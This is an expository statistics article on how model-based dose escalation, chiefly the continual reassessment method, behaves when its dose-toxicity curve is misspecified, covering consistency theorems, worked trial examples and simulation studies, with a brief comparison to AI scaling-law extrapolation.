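# Misspecified dose-toxicity models and the robustness of model-based dose escalation, compared with scaling laws for AI

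## How model-based dose escalation works and how its curve can be wrong

Model-based dose escalation is a way of choosing doses in the first human trials of toxic drugs, mainly cancer drugs. After each patient or small group of patients, investigators refit a curve that relates dose to the risk of severe side effects and use it to pick the next dose. The curve almost always has the wrong shape, because nobody knows the true relation when the trial starts. Such designs still often end at the right dose, and since the 1990s statisticians have learned a good deal about when they succeed or fail.

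### The task of a first trial

A drug's first trial (phase I) has to find a dose worth testing further. For most cancer drugs, investigators assume that a higher dose works better against the tumour but harms more patients, so they want the highest dose with a tolerable rate of harm. They record whether each patient has a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT), a side effect severe enough to count against the dose. They also set a target toxicity rate, the probability of DLT they aim for. *Continual Reassessment and Related Dose-Finding Designs* (O'Quigley and Conaway, 2010) gives 0.20, 0.25 and 0.33 as common choices. The maximum tolerated dose (MTD) is the available dose whose true probability of DLT is closest to the target. Only a short list of doses is available in a trial, often about five, and perhaps none of them matches the target exactly.

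Dose-finding trials have few patients. Villacampa, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the reporting quality of early phase dose-finding trial protocols*, examined 58 protocols for cancer trials and found a median of 30 patients in the dose-finding part, with the middle half of the trials between 18 and 45. These patients are ill, and a dose that is too low gives them no real chance of benefit, while one that is too high may injure them. O'Quigley and Conaway therefore set the trial two goals, to estimate the MTD and to treat as many of its patients as possible at or near that dose. Spreading the patients over all the doses would be better for estimating the whole curve, but it would be unethical in a phase I trial. As a result, the data are concentrated around one or two doses, and the rest of the curve stays poorly known.

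Most trials choose doses by a fixed rule. The most common is the 3+3 design, which Cheung (2010) describes in full in *Stochastic Approximation and Modern Model-Based Designs for Dose-Finding Clinical Trials*. The investigators treat three patients at a dose. If none has a DLT, they go up one dose; if one does, they treat three more at the same dose and go up only if none of those has a DLT. Once two or more patients at a dose have had a DLT, the trial stops and the next lower dose becomes the MTD. Li, Zhou and Yan (2024), in *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology*, found this rule in about 74 percent of the cancer trials they reviewed from 2020 to 2022, and model-based designs in about 10 percent. The rule is easy to follow, but it has no target DLT rate, and each decision uses only the outcomes at the current dose. A model-based design uses the outcomes at all doses, so a DLT at the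 third dose also raises the estimated risk at the second and the fourth. Statisticians call this borrowing strength. It gets more information from a small sample, but it also lets a wrong curve cause errors, because the curve's shape determines how much a result at one dose counts at another.

### The continual reassessment method

O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher (1990) introduced the best-known model-based design, the continual reassessment method (CRM), in *Continual reassessment method*. They argued that the shape of the dose-toxicity curve is "of little interest" in these trials, and that a model only needs to be reasonably close to the truth around the target dose.

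Before the first patient arrives, the investigators fix the target rate and write down a guess at the probability of DLT for each dose: p_1 for the lowest, p_2 for the next, and so on. This list is the skeleton, and it stays the same for the whole trial. The working model, the curve that the design assumes, then takes the probability of DLT at dose i to be

p_i^a, with a above 0.

The exponent a is the only thing the data can change. At a = 1 the curve is the skeleton itself. Because every p_i lies between 0 and 1, a larger exponent lowers the estimated risk at all doses and a smaller one raises it at all doses. Guesses of 0.07 and 0.20, for instance, become 0.26 and 0.45 at a = 0.5, and about 0.005 and 0.04 at a = 2. The data can push the whole curve up or down in this way but cannot steepen it between two particular doses. (Many papers write the exponent as exp(a), so that a can take any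 real value. The family of curves is the same.)

The skeleton is a set of guesses, usually based on clinicians' judgement and earlier studies. In *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method*, Wheeler, Mander and colleagues (2019) warn that values too close together slow the escalation and values too far apart make the trial converge poorly on the MTD.

As outcomes come in, the investigators estimate a using the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed outcomes as a function of a. Each patient treated at dose i contributes a factor of p_i^a if they had a DLT and 1 − p_i^a if they did not, and the likelihood is the product of these factors over all patients so far. Investigators usually derive an estimate from the likelihood in one of two ways.

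- **Posterior mean.** In the Bayesian version the investigators start from a prior distribution for a and multiply it by the likelihood to get a posterior distribution. O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher suggested an exponential prior with mean 1, which centres the prior on the skeleton. They put the posterior mean of a into the working model, mainly to save computing. Later users more often average p_i^a itself over the posterior.
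- **Maximum likelihood.** Here there is no prior, and the estimate is the value of a that makes the likelihood largest.

Either way, the result is an estimated probability of DLT for every dose, including doses that no patient has received. The next patient or cohort (a group treated together, commonly one to three people) gets the dose whose estimate is closest to the target. After the last patient, the same calculation gives the recommended MTD, so in effect each patient receives the dose that the investigators would have recommended if the trial had ended just before that patient's treatment.

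Trial teams usually add rules to the model's calculation. Many forbid skipping an untested dose when escalating, or start below the dose they believe to be the MTD. Some consider only doses whose estimated toxicity does not exceed the target and choose the closest, which protects patients from overdoses but may slow escalation. Another common requirement is coherence, Cheung's term for the principle that the dose should not go up right after a patient has had a DLT, or down right after a patient has not. Cheung notes that the one-stage Bayesian CRM satisfies this principle without an added rule.

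A trial can stop when it reaches its planned number of patients. Wheeler and colleagues list grounds for stopping earlier: a high probability, say 90 percent, that even the lowest dose is too toxic; a narrow enough interval around the estimate; a set number of patients in a row at one dose; or a high probability that the next few patients would all get the same dose whatever happened to them.

### Getting started

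Maximum likelihood gives an estimate only after at least one patient has had a DLT and at least one has not. If no patient has had a DLT, every factor in the likelihood has the form 1 − p_i^a, which increases with a, so no finite exponent maximizes the likelihood and the estimated risk goes to zero at every dose. If every patient has had a DLT, the estimated risk goes to 1 at every dose. Users of maximum likelihood therefore run the trial in two stages. They raise the dose by a simple rule until both outcomes have occurred, then fit the curve.

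The first stage can be long. Wheeler and colleagues describe a trial of the drug rViscumin in solid tumours in which the first ten patients, treated one at a time at ten rising doses from 10 to 3,200 ng/kg, had no DLT. The eleventh had one at 4,000 ng/kg, and the trial switched to model-based dosing. The safety committee later decided that this event had not been a DLT. The trial ended after 37 patients with three DLTs and a recommended dose of 5,600 ng/kg. The estimated DLT rate at that dose was 0.16, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.44.

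A prior supplies an estimate before any data exist, so no first stage is needed, but it can also lead to alarmingly large jumps in dose. In a leukaemia trial that Wheeler and colleagues describe, the investigators used a different one-parameter curve with the same exponential prior. After three patients at the lowest of five doses had no DLT, the estimated DLT rate was closest to the target at the highest dose, which was twelve times as large. The investigators overrode this result and went to the third dose. The trial ended at the fourth dose, where four of twelve patients had a DLT, against a target of 33 percent.

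### A trial of 16 patients

O'Quigley and Conaway retell an illustrative example that O'Quigley and Shen published in 1996. It has six doses with known true toxicity rates and a target rate of 0.20. Level 2, with a true rate of 0.22, is the MTD.

The first stage went up in groups of three. None of the three patients at level 1 had a DLT, and neither did any of the three at level 2. At level 3, two of three did. With both outcomes now on record, the likelihood was

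(1 − 0.04^a)^3 × (1 − 0.07^a)^3 × (0.20^a)^2 × (1 − 0.20^a),

which is largest at a = 0.715. The exponent fell below 1 because two DLTs in three patients at level 3 are more than the skeleton's 0.20 would lead one to expect, and the fall raised the estimates at all six levels.

| Dose level | True rate | Skeleton | Fitted rate after 9 patients | Fitted rate after 16 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
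| 1 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.101 | 0.15 |
| 2 (MTD) | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.149 | 0.212 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.316 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.472 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.652 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.775 | 0.81 |

Level 2, with an estimated DLT rate of 0.149, was closest to the target of 0.20, so the tenth patient received it. That patient had no DLT, the exponent rose to 0.759, and level 2 was still closest. It stayed closest for all the remaining patients and became the recommended MTD, with an estimated rate of 0.212 and a 90 percent confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.39. That estimate fits two DLTs among the ten patients treated at level 2, and it implies a final exponent of about 0.583, which gives the other figures in the last column.

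Cheung's version of the 3+3 rule would have selected the same dose after nine patients, with three treated at level 2 and no DLT among them. The seven additional patients in the CRM trial made it possible to estimate the risk at that dose, though with wide uncertainty.

### Three questions about a wrong curve

The skeleton in this example was a poor guess. It put the MTD at level 3, where nearly half of patients would have a DLT. This would do no lasting harm if some exponent could turn the skeleton into the true curve, but each dose needs a different exponent to reproduce its true rate. At level 1 the exponent is log 0.03 divided by log 0.04, or 1.09, and at the other five levels it is 0.57, 0.50, 0.49, 0.37 and 0.14. The model is therefore misspecified, meaning that no value of its parameters reproduces the true curve at every dose. It can match any one dose exactly, but only by getting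 others wrong. Misspecification is normal in a CRM trial, because there is no reason to expect a single exponent to convert all six guessed rates into the true ones.

Without a curve, a trial can get stuck at too low a dose. Cheung gives an example that assumes only that risk rises with dose. The target is again 0.20 and patients enter in pairs. Neither patient in the first pair, at level 1, has a DLT, but one in the second pair, at level 2, does. The estimated risk at level 2 is now 0.50, so the trial returns to level 1. No result there can lower the estimate for level 2, so the trial stays at level 1 however many patients there have no DLT. If level 2 is the MTD, with a rate of 0.20, the chance of getting stuck is at least 0.36. With a curve, even a wrong one, good results at level 1 would lower the estimated risk at level 2.

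Since the curve stays, we need to ask in what sense it is wrong. People often confuse three questions: whether the whole curve is right, whether it is right near the target, and whether the design ends at the right dose. The answers can be very different, as the 16-patient trial shows.

The final curve described the six doses poorly as a whole. It estimated the risk at level 1 as 0.15 when the true risk was 0.03, and it underestimated the risk at level 6 by 14 percentage points. More patients would not have fixed this, because no exponent makes the curve match the true risks at all six doses.

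The estimate was much better near the target, at 0.212 against a true 0.22 at level 2. This fits O'Quigley and Conaway's description of the models as flexible enough to estimate accurately near the doses where most patients were treated, but unreliable further away. They also report that confidence intervals for the risk at the recommended dose are quite accurate even with 16 patients.

A trial can end at the right dose even when the curve is wrong, because the method chooses the dose whose estimated risk is closest to 0.20. O'Quigley and Conaway point out that the possible exponents divide into intervals, one for each dose. With this skeleton and target, any exponent between about 0.55 and 0.79 selects level 2. After nine patients the curve was well off even near the target, estimating 0.149 for a true risk of 0.22 and 0.316 for a true risk of 0.45, but it still selected the right dose.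 A curve that is more accurate at the right dose can also select the wrong one. An exponent of 0.54 would give 0.24 at level 2, only 0.02 above the true risk, but it would also give 0.18 at level 1, which is closer to 0.20, so the next patient would get a dose with a true risk of 0.03. In the actual trial, a third DLT among the ten patients at level 2 would have lowered the exponent to about 0.48 and changed the recommendation to level 1.

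Advocates of the method differ on how much comfort to take from its successes. Wheeler and colleagues tell clinicians that a one-parameter model will certainly reach a reliable estimate of the MTD, whichever model is chosen, so long as the skeleton is reasonably spaced. Cheung is more cautious, saying that the CRM is consistent (its recommended dose converges to the MTD as the number of patients grows without limit) under certain kinds of misspecification but not in general. Cheung's statement is safer, and statisticians took some years to find the conditions for consistency.

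AI developers now face the same problem. They train a series of small models, fit a scaling law (a formula that predicts a model's loss, meaning its prediction error, or its test performance from its size, data or training compute), and use it to predict what a far larger model should be able to do before they train it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes predicting GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute, and calls accurate prediction of future capabilities important for safety. *Signal and Noise* (2025) calls predictions from small experiments "ubiquitous" in language model development but cautions that they are not always reliable. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) found that with rigorous tuning scaling laws hold even for models of a few million parameters, but that developers must extrapolate them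 with care. Like a dose-toxicity curve, a scaling law may have the wrong shape, so a developer using one to decide whether the next model will be dangerous has to know whether the decision can still be right if it does.

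## The first consistency theorem, 1990 to 1996

In *Continual reassessment method*, O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher asked only that the model be close to the true dose-toxicity curve near the target. This is plausible as long as most of the data come from doses near the target, because those data pull the fitted curve towards the true one at those doses.

But patients are concentrated near the target only if the design has already used the curve to assign them there. Early in a trial, the data usually come from low doses, and the design has to use the curve to predict toxicity at doses that nobody has received. With a wrongly shaped curve, the design might assign patients to a dose that is too low, fit the results there well, and keep recommending that dose. Ruling this out required showing that a design with a wrong curve converges to the MTD regardless of which doses its first patients received.

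The 1990 paper relied on simulations, which its authors took as a sign of "real promise". Simulations are weaker evidence than they look, as Oron (2008) argues in *Up-and-Down and the Percentile-Finding Problem*, because researchers can bias them unintentionally, most often by testing a design on "true" curves that its own model fits well. Oron also cites psychophysics, where Watson and Pelli had introduced a similar Bayesian design, QUEST, about ten years before the CRM. In 2005 two researchers who had worked on both QUEST and simpler alternatives compared five designs by simulation, and QUEST performed worst, especially on robustness. This result does not carry over directly to the CRM, because QUEST used a different curve and a different rule for choosing the next dose, but it suggests that a proof was worth having.

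### What Shen and O'Quigley proved

In 1996, Shen and O'Quigley published the first proof that, under certain conditions, a CRM with a misspecified working model still converges to the MTD with probability one. Convergence here means that if any such trial went on forever, every patient after some point would receive the MTD, as Oron, Azriel and Hoff explain in *Convergence of Nonparametric Long-Memory Dose-Finding Designs* (2009). They knew of only two other published convergence proofs for designs that use all the accumulated data, although statisticians had proposed dozens of such designs since 1990.

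The theorem covers the version of the CRM that estimates the exponent by maximum likelihood. To state its assumptions, let θ be the target toxicity rate, R_i the true probability of DLT at dose i, and m the number of the MTD dose.

- The true risk rises with dose, so R_1 < R_2 < … , with every rate strictly between 0 and 1. One dose is strictly closer to θ than all the others.
- The working model is monotone. For any fixed a, p_i^a rises with dose, and as a increases, p_i^a falls smoothly at every dose.
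- The exponent lies in a bounded interval. At one end of the interval the model must put every dose above the target, and at the other end every dose below it. The interval must also be wide enough for the model to match the true rate at any single dose. For the six-dose example of the previous section, an interval from 0.1 to 5 would do.
- The estimating function, the expression that maximum likelihood sets to zero, is continuous and strictly monotone in a.
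- For each dose i, let a_i be the exponent that makes the model exactly right at that dose, so that p_i^(a_i) = R_i, or a_i = log R_i / log p_i. Let S be the set of exponents under which the model picks the true MTD, that is, all a for which |p_m^a − θ| < |p_i^a − θ| at every other dose i. Every a_i must lie in S.

The power model p_i^a meets the second and fourth assumptions automatically, and the third is easy to satisfy. The last assumption is the most restrictive. Oron and colleagues describe it by saying that each dose "nominates" another. Level 4, for instance, nominates the dose that would be the MTD under the model if the model were fitted to match the true toxicity probability at level 4. The theorem requires every dose to nominate the true MTD.

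Accounts of the theorem differ on whether the MTD's true rate must equal the target exactly. Chen and Mozgunov (2024), in *Design specification of Partial Ordering Continual Reassessment Method based on consistency conditions*, list this as an assumption, while O'Quigley and Conaway require only that the rate be as close to the target as the available doses allow. Their version is more useful because a short list of doses will rarely include one whose true rate equals the target, and the argument below does not need an exact match.

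### Why the condition is enough

Maximum likelihood looks for the exponent at which the slope of the log-likelihood is zero. Statisticians call this slope the score. For the power model, the average score over n patients is

I_n(a) = (1/n) × the sum over patients of |log p| × (p^a − y) / (1 − p^a),

where p is the skeleton value at the patient's dose and y is 1 if the patient had a DLT and 0 if not. A patient without a DLT adds a positive term, which pushes the exponent up and all the estimated risks down. A patient with a DLT adds −|log p|, which pushes the other way. In the six-dose example this push has size 3.2 at level 1 and only 0.36 at level 6, because a DLT at a dose with a low guessed risk is stronger evidence that the guesses are too low.

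The proof first replaces each outcome y with its true probability, which hardly changes the average in a long trial. This holds even though each patient's dose depends on earlier patients' outcomes, because once the dose is fixed, the difference between the outcome and the true rate is zero on average, and these differences cancel out over a long series. Similarly, Oron and colleagues prove that under any design, if a dose receives an unlimited number of patients, its observed DLT rate converges to the true rate. Shen and O'Quigley needed the cancellation to hold for all exponents at once.

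The next step is to group the patients by dose. If w_i is the share of patients treated at dose i, the average score becomes a weighted sum over doses:

Ĩ_n(a) = the sum over doses of w_i × |log p_i| × (p_i^a − R_i) / (1 − p_i^a).

Each term in this sum is zero at a = a_i, positive for smaller exponents and negative for larger ones. The sum is therefore positive when a is below all the a_i and negative when a is above all of them, so it must cross zero somewhere between the smallest a_i and the largest, and the shares w_i determine where. In the six-dose example, a very large trial with its patients split equally among the first three levels would give an estimated exponent of about 0.64. Fitting each of those levels alone would give exponents of 1.09, 0.57 and 0.50.

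Suppose all the a_i lie in S. Since S is an interval, everything between the smallest and largest a_i is in S too, including the point where the sum crosses zero. The estimate gets closer and closer to that point, so after some finite number of patients it enters S and stays there. From then on the model picks the MTD for every patient.

The argument holds for any shares w_i, which resolves the worry about early doses. Data from any dose or mixture of doses lead to an exponent that selects the MTD, whether the first hundred patients were at level 1 or level 6.

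### The six-dose example

O'Quigley and Shen's six-dose trial, with its target of 0.20, has become a standard illustration of the CRM. *Obtaining the Optimal Dose in Alcohol Dependence Studies* reuses it with the same figures to introduce the method to researchers in another field. The trial is also convenient for testing the theorem because its true rates are known.

To check the condition, we need the range of exponents that selects each dose. O'Quigley and Conaway explain how to find the boundaries between these ranges. Each boundary is the exponent at which the estimated risks of two neighboring doses are equally far from the target, one below it and one above, so that they add up to twice the target, here 0.40. For levels 1 and 2, solving 0.04^a + 0.07^a = 0.40 gives a = 0.552, where the estimated risks are 0.169 and 0.231. The other boundaries are found the same way.

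| Dose level | Skeleton p_i | True rate R_i | a_i | Exponents that select this level | Level it nominates | True rates that would satisfy the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 1.089 | below 0.552 | 3 | 0.078 to 0.169 |
| 2 (MTD) | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.569 | 0.552 to 0.794 | 2 | 0.121 to 0.231 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.496 | 0.794 to 1.256 | 1 | 0.279 to 0.412 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.487 | 1.256 to 2.083 | 1 | 0.435 to 0.560 |
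| 5 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.373 | 2.083 to 3.560 | 1 | 0.622 to 0.719 |
| 6 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.144 | above 3.560 | 1 | 0.753 to 0.821 |

The set S is the interval from 0.552 to 0.794, and only level 2 has its a_i inside. With level 1's a_i, the model would recommend level 3, and with the a_i of any of the four levels above the MTD, it would recommend level 1. The field's teaching example therefore does not meet the theorem's conditions. It still fails when the exact-hit assumption holds. If we raise the target to 0.22 so that level 2 hits it exactly, S moves to roughly 0.52 to 0.74, and level 2 is still the only level with its a_i inside.

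The last column gives the range in which each true rate must fall for the theorem to apply with this skeleton and target. Five of the six rates fall outside their ranges, level 3 by about four percentage points and level 6 by about thirteen. The theorem's condition is thus much stricter than that of the 1990 argument. A true rate of 0.95 at the top dose, where the limit is 0.82, is enough to violate it. According to Oron and colleagues, Cheung and Chappell also concluded in 2002 that the condition required the model to match the truth very closely across the entire dose range. In his thesis, Oron calls this unrealistic for one-parameter models and says that the theorem in effect covers only "mildly misspecified" ones.

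Level 1 is safer and levels 3 to 6 are more toxic than the condition allows, so the true curve is too steep for the theorem. Yet a steep curve should make the MTD easier to find, because the doses on either side of it have risks very different from its own. Cheung considers it reasonable for a design to select the MTD more often as the MTD becomes better separated from its neighbours. The condition excludes this easier case, so it is probably stronger than it needs to be.

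The problem is that this skeleton is too flat for the true dose-toxicity curve, not that it guesses the MTD at level 3. Suppose the investigators had raised every guess to the power 0.6, which would have made level 2 their prior choice. The family of curves would be the same, since the exponent can undo the change. Every a_i and every boundary would be larger by the same factor, so each dose would lead to the same recommendation as before. Only the relative spacing of the guesses therefore matters for the theorem.

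The theorem gives a sufficient condition, so the design could still work in the example even though the proof does not apply. If nearly all the patients so far had been at level 1, the exponent would be close to 1.09 and the next patient would get level 3, so the estimate is not confined to S. The trial might still correct itself from there, and Cheung and Chappell proposed a weaker condition under which it should.

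### Settling close to the target

Shen and O'Quigley also studied the design under much broader conditions. According to O'Quigley and Conaway, it still converges under those conditions to a dose whose risk is not far from the MTD's, but that dose may not be the MTD.

Changing the true rate at level 1 in the example from 0.03 to 0.175 produces such a case. Level 2, at 0.22, is still the MTD, because it is 0.02 from the target and level 1 is 0.025 from it. In a trial that has treated nearly all its patients at level 1, the exponent that matches the rate of 0.175 there is 0.541, which puts level 2 at 0.237. Level 1 looks closer to the target, so the trial stays there. Data from more patients at level 1 support the estimate at that level but do not correct the estimate at level 2, which is too high by less than two percentage points. Another trial with the same true rates might settle at level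 2, because the model also recommends level 2 when it is fitted to data from that level.

This error hardly matters for patients, because a risk of 17.5 percent is about as acceptable as one of 22 percent when the target is 20 percent. But it is a failure of statistical consistency, so Cheung's caution was justified. Wheeler and colleagues assured clinicians of more than this theorem proves.

### What convergence means for a real trial

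The theorem does not give the number of patients needed for convergence, which can be very large. In the original example, a trial that has reached level 2 and treated all its patients there will stay at level 2 as long as the observed DLT rate is below 0.231, the boundary found above. The true rate is 0.22, which leaves a margin of about 0.011. With 30 patients, the probability of seven or more DLTs is about one half, and that many would put the observed rate over the boundary and send the next patient down to level 1, where the true risk is 3 percent. It takes about 1,500 patients for the standard error of the observed rate to shrink to the size of the margin. In an actual trial some patients would be at other doses, and their results would shift these figures, but a trial of the median size, 30 patients, is still far from the limit that the theorem describes.

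According to Oron's thesis, good behaviour with unlimited data guarantees nothing in a small sample, but it can help explain what happens in small trials. Chen and Mozgunov make the stronger argument that a design that would pick the wrong dose even with unlimited data has a basic defect, which can show up in trials of ordinary size.

The theorem also doesn't cover the prior, since it concerns maximum likelihood. Oron and colleagues remark that people widely take it as a general proof that the CRM is robust to misspecification, although the original design was Bayesian. The data should outweigh any reasonable prior in a very long trial, but the prior can matter a great deal in a short one, as the intervals in the table show. The exponential prior with mean 1, which O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher suggested, puts a probability of about 42 percent on exponents below 0.552, which select level 1,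 and only about 12 percent on those that select level 2. Few investigators would guess this from the skeleton, which points to level 3. O'Quigley and Conaway recommend starting from the intervals instead and choosing a prior that gives each one the intended probability. Investigators who have no preference among six doses can give each interval a probability of one sixth, and those who doubt that the lowest dose is the right one can give it 0.05 and the other five 0.19 each.

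A trial can converge to the MTD without recovering the dose-toxicity curve. If the example trial settles at level 2, the exponent converges to 0.569, and the estimated risks at the six levels converge to 0.16, 0.22, 0.40, 0.55, 0.71 and 0.82. Only the estimate for level 2 is correct, and the others are almost the same as they were after 16 patients. Adding a second parameter would not fix this, because a trial that has settled at one dose provides information only about the toxicity rate at that dose.

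Shen and O'Quigley showed, however, that when the design converges to the MTD, the estimated risk at that dose is approximately normally distributed around the true rate R_m for large n, with variance R_m(1 − R_m)/n. Statisticians call this estimate fully efficient because it has the same variance we would get by treating all n patients at the MTD and counting the DLTs. The patients treated at other doses early on become a negligible share of the total, and the wrong curve causes no bias at the MTD because p_m^a can match any single rate exactly.

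Even a fully efficient estimate is very uncertain in a small trial. With a true rate of 0.22 and 30 patients, the formula gives a standard error of 0.076, so a 95 percent interval would run from about 0.07 to 0.37. In 1992, O'Quigley had used simulations over a fairly broad range of true curves to check how well the formula describes finite trials. O'Quigley and Conaway report that the average squared error mostly agreed with the formula. In some cases it was smaller, because the estimate's bias happened to go in the right direction, and in a few it was large enough to suggest that a better design might be possible.

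## Weaker conditions and how often they hold, 2002 to 2012

In the six-dose example, level 2 is the only dose that nominates the MTD, so the 1996 theorem does not apply. But a wrong nomination does no lasting harm if it moves the trial in the right direction. Cheung and Chappell (2002), in *A Simple Technique to Evaluate Model Sensitivity in the Continual Reassessment Method*, built on this idea. They thought the 1996 condition probably stricter than necessary and conjectured that the CRM would still converge to the MTD under three weaker requirements:

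- The MTD nominates itself.
- Every dose below the MTD nominates some dose above itself.
- Every dose above the MTD nominates some dose below itself.

Together these requirements are called the funnelling condition because they should funnel patients towards the MTD from both sides. The model's recommendation at any given dose may overshoot the MTD, as long as it is in the right direction.

The six-dose example meets all three. Level 1 nominates level 3, level 2 nominates itself, and levels 3 to 6 all nominate level 1.

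### Why a wrong nomination can be harmless

These nominations don't keep the trial moving between levels 1 and 3 forever. Suppose that a long trial has treated nearly everyone at level 1 and its estimated exponent is 1.0. The model then picks level 3. Data from level 3 alone would give an exponent of 0.496, so new patients there lower the estimate on average. After several hundred patients, one more result can change the estimate only slightly, so it can't skip the range from 0.552 to 0.794, where the model picks level 2. Once the estimate enters that range, patients receive level 2, and their results move it towards 0.569, which is also in the range. The estimate may still fall below 0.552 for a while by chance. The trial then returns to level 1, where the results raise the estimate again.

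The same reasoning works for any curve that meets the condition. Results from patients treated below the MTD raise the exponent, and with it the dose, while results from patients treated above the MTD lower both. This is only a sketch, because it ignores the randomness of the outcomes. Cheung and Chappell had no proof either, but they supported the conjecture with simulations.

Funnelling is much easier to satisfy than the 1996 condition because it removes half of the limits on the true rates. In the six-dose example, the rate at level 1 no longer has a lower limit, and the rate at level 6 only has to exceed 0.281 instead of falling between 0.753 and 0.821. A curve can therefore no longer fail by being too steep, which is why the example failed the 1996 condition.

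A dose below the MTD has a true rate below the target, since otherwise it would be closer to the target than the MTD is. If we fit the model exactly to such a dose, the model puts all lower doses even further below the target, so the dose can nominate only itself or a higher one. Similarly, a dose above the MTD can nominate only itself or a lower one. Funnelling therefore fails only if the MTD does not nominate itself or another dose nominates itself.

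### Two curves that fail

Both failures can occur with an ordinary skeleton and plausible true rates. One example has five doses, a target of 0.30 and the skeleton 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.80. The boundaries between the doses, found as before, are at exponents of 0.459, 0.628, 1 and 2.865. The third is 1 because 0.20 and 0.40 add up to twice the target.

| Dose level | Skeleton | Exponents that select it | Curve A: true rate | a_i | Nominates | Curve B: true rate | a_i | Nominates |
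|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | below 0.459 | 0.04 | 1.074 | 4 | 0.04 | 1.074 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.459 to 0.628 | 0.15 | 0.824 | 3 | 0.09 | 1.046 | 4 |
| 3 (MTD) | 0.20 | 0.628 to 1 | 0.28 | 0.791 | 3 | 0.19 | 1.032 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 1 to 2.865 | 0.39 | 1.028 | 4 | 0.42 | 0.947 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.80 | above 2.865 | 0.60 | 2.289 | 4 | 0.75 | 1.289 | 4 |

On curve A, the model can recommend either level 3 or level 4, depending on which level supplied most of the data. Suppose a trial has treated nearly all its patients at level 4 and seen DLTs in 39 percent of them. The fitted exponent is then 1.028, which gives an estimated DLT rate of 19.1 percent at level 3, where the true rate is 28 percent. Level 4 is 9 percentage points above the target and level 3 appears to be 11 below it, so the trial stays at level 4. Treating more patients there only confirms the 39 percent rate, so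 the trial can continue indefinitely at level 4 even though level 3 would cause DLTs in fewer patients and is closer to the target.

However, a trial can easily leave level 4. The next patient gets level 3 if the observed DLT rate at level 4 goes above 0.40, and with 100 patients at level 4 the standard error of that rate is about 0.05, five times the gap between the true rate and 0.40. A trial is much less likely to leave level 3, because if all its patients are there, it stays as long as the observed rate is between 0.20 and 0.364. Most long trials on curve A would therefore probably end at the MTD, though this isn't guaranteed.

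On curve B, no dose is selected by the model when it is fitted to data from that dose alone. Level 3 is narrowly the MTD, with a true rate 11 points below the target, while level 4 is 12 points above it. Data from level 3 give an exponent of 1.032, which selects level 4, and data from level 4 give 0.947, which selects level 3. The trial therefore can't settle at either dose. The exponent approaches 1, the boundary between the two selections, and patients keep alternating between the doses, with about 60 percent treated at level 3 and 40 percent at level 4. Their average risk is about 28 percent, which is close to the target, although neither dose's own rate is. The recommended dose depends on when the trial stops, and later patients are affected by the choice because level 3 harms 19 percent of them and level 4 harms 42 percent.

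### How often the conditions hold

These curves were chosen to fail, so we can't use them to estimate how common failure is. To study that, Oron and colleagues generated 2,500 random dose-toxicity curves for five doses and another 2,500 for ten, all with a target of 0.30. They did not simulate any patients, because the true rates and the skeleton are enough to compute every nomination and check whether the conditions hold.

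The researchers generated each curve by drawing the increases in risk from one dose to the next from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of splitting a whole into random positive parts. They also drew the distribution's parameters, which control what kinds of curves are likely, at random from a fixed pool. They limited the size of the increases to exclude curves on which neighbouring doses had almost the same risk or very different risks. They wanted a varied but fairly realistic collection that did not depend on anyone's choice of favourable examples, a weakness of earlier simulations.

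For the CRM they used the power model with one common type of skeleton, in which the guesses roughly double from dose to dose. Their five-dose example is the skeleton in the table above, and they cite a 2004 sarcoma trial as a source for this kind of choice. They compared the CRM with an interval design, which has no curve and uses only the observed DLT rate at the current dose. The dose stays the same if that rate lies within a fixed interval around the target, goes up one level if the rate is below the interval, and goes down one level if it is above.

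| Percentage of random curves | Five doses | Ten doses |
|---|---|---|
| CRM: the 1996 conditions hold | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| CRM: only funnelling holds | 25.0 | 44.4 |
| CRM: two or more doses nominate themselves | 56.3 | 41.4 |
| CRM: the MTD does not nominate itself | 17.0 | 13.4 |
| Interval design, target ± 0.05: convergence to the MTD guaranteed | 53.9 | 41.8 |
| Interval design, target ± 0.10: convergence to the MTD guaranteed | 36.2 | 7.0 |

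The 1996 conditions almost never held. With five doses, the model curves that met them were on average about half as far from the true curve as those that did not, and with ten doses about a third as far. Oron and colleagues considered funnelling far more realistic, but it still failed for 73 percent of the five-dose curves and 55 percent of the ten-dose curves.

These percentages don't measure how often real trials fail. The random curves may be very different from those of real drugs, and another skeleton would have given different results for the same curves. A trial on a curve that fails the conditions may still end at the MTD, as most trials on curve A probably would. The conditions also concern trials of unlimited length, so they don't determine how often a trial of 30 patients picks the right dose.

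Many of the failures would also do patients little harm. Among the five-dose curves on which the model would recommend staying at any of several doses, 82 percent had at least two doses within 10 percentage points of the target, and among the ten-dose curves nearly all did. Settling on the wrong one of two such doses is a small mistake. Larger errors are possible, though, because on at least 9.6 percent of all the five-dose curves the model would recommend staying at some dose more than 10 points from the target.

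The skeleton helps to explain these larger errors. With guesses of 0.40 and 0.80 for the top two doses, a model fitted to level 4's true toxicity rate selects level 4 if that rate is anywhere from 0.072 to 0.40, and a model fitted to level 5's true rate selects level 5 if that rate is below 0.528. If the true rates were 0.30 at level 4 and 0.50 at level 5, a trial could therefore settle at level 5 and harm half the patients treated there. The lower doses are much less prone to this error. The corresponding range for level 2 is only 0.236 to 0.347.

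### What an interval design can guarantee

The interval design did better in part because it converges under weaker conditions. Oron and colleagues proved that it converges to the MTD if the MTD is the only dose whose true rate lies within the interval. Suppose that, after some point, the trial visited only doses above the MTD. The observed rate at the lowest dose it kept visiting would converge to that dose's true rate, which is above the interval, so the design would eventually step down from it, contradicting the assumption. The same argument rules out a trial that stays below the MTD. The trial therefore keeps returning to the MTD, and it stays there once the observed rate at that dose is reliably within the interval.

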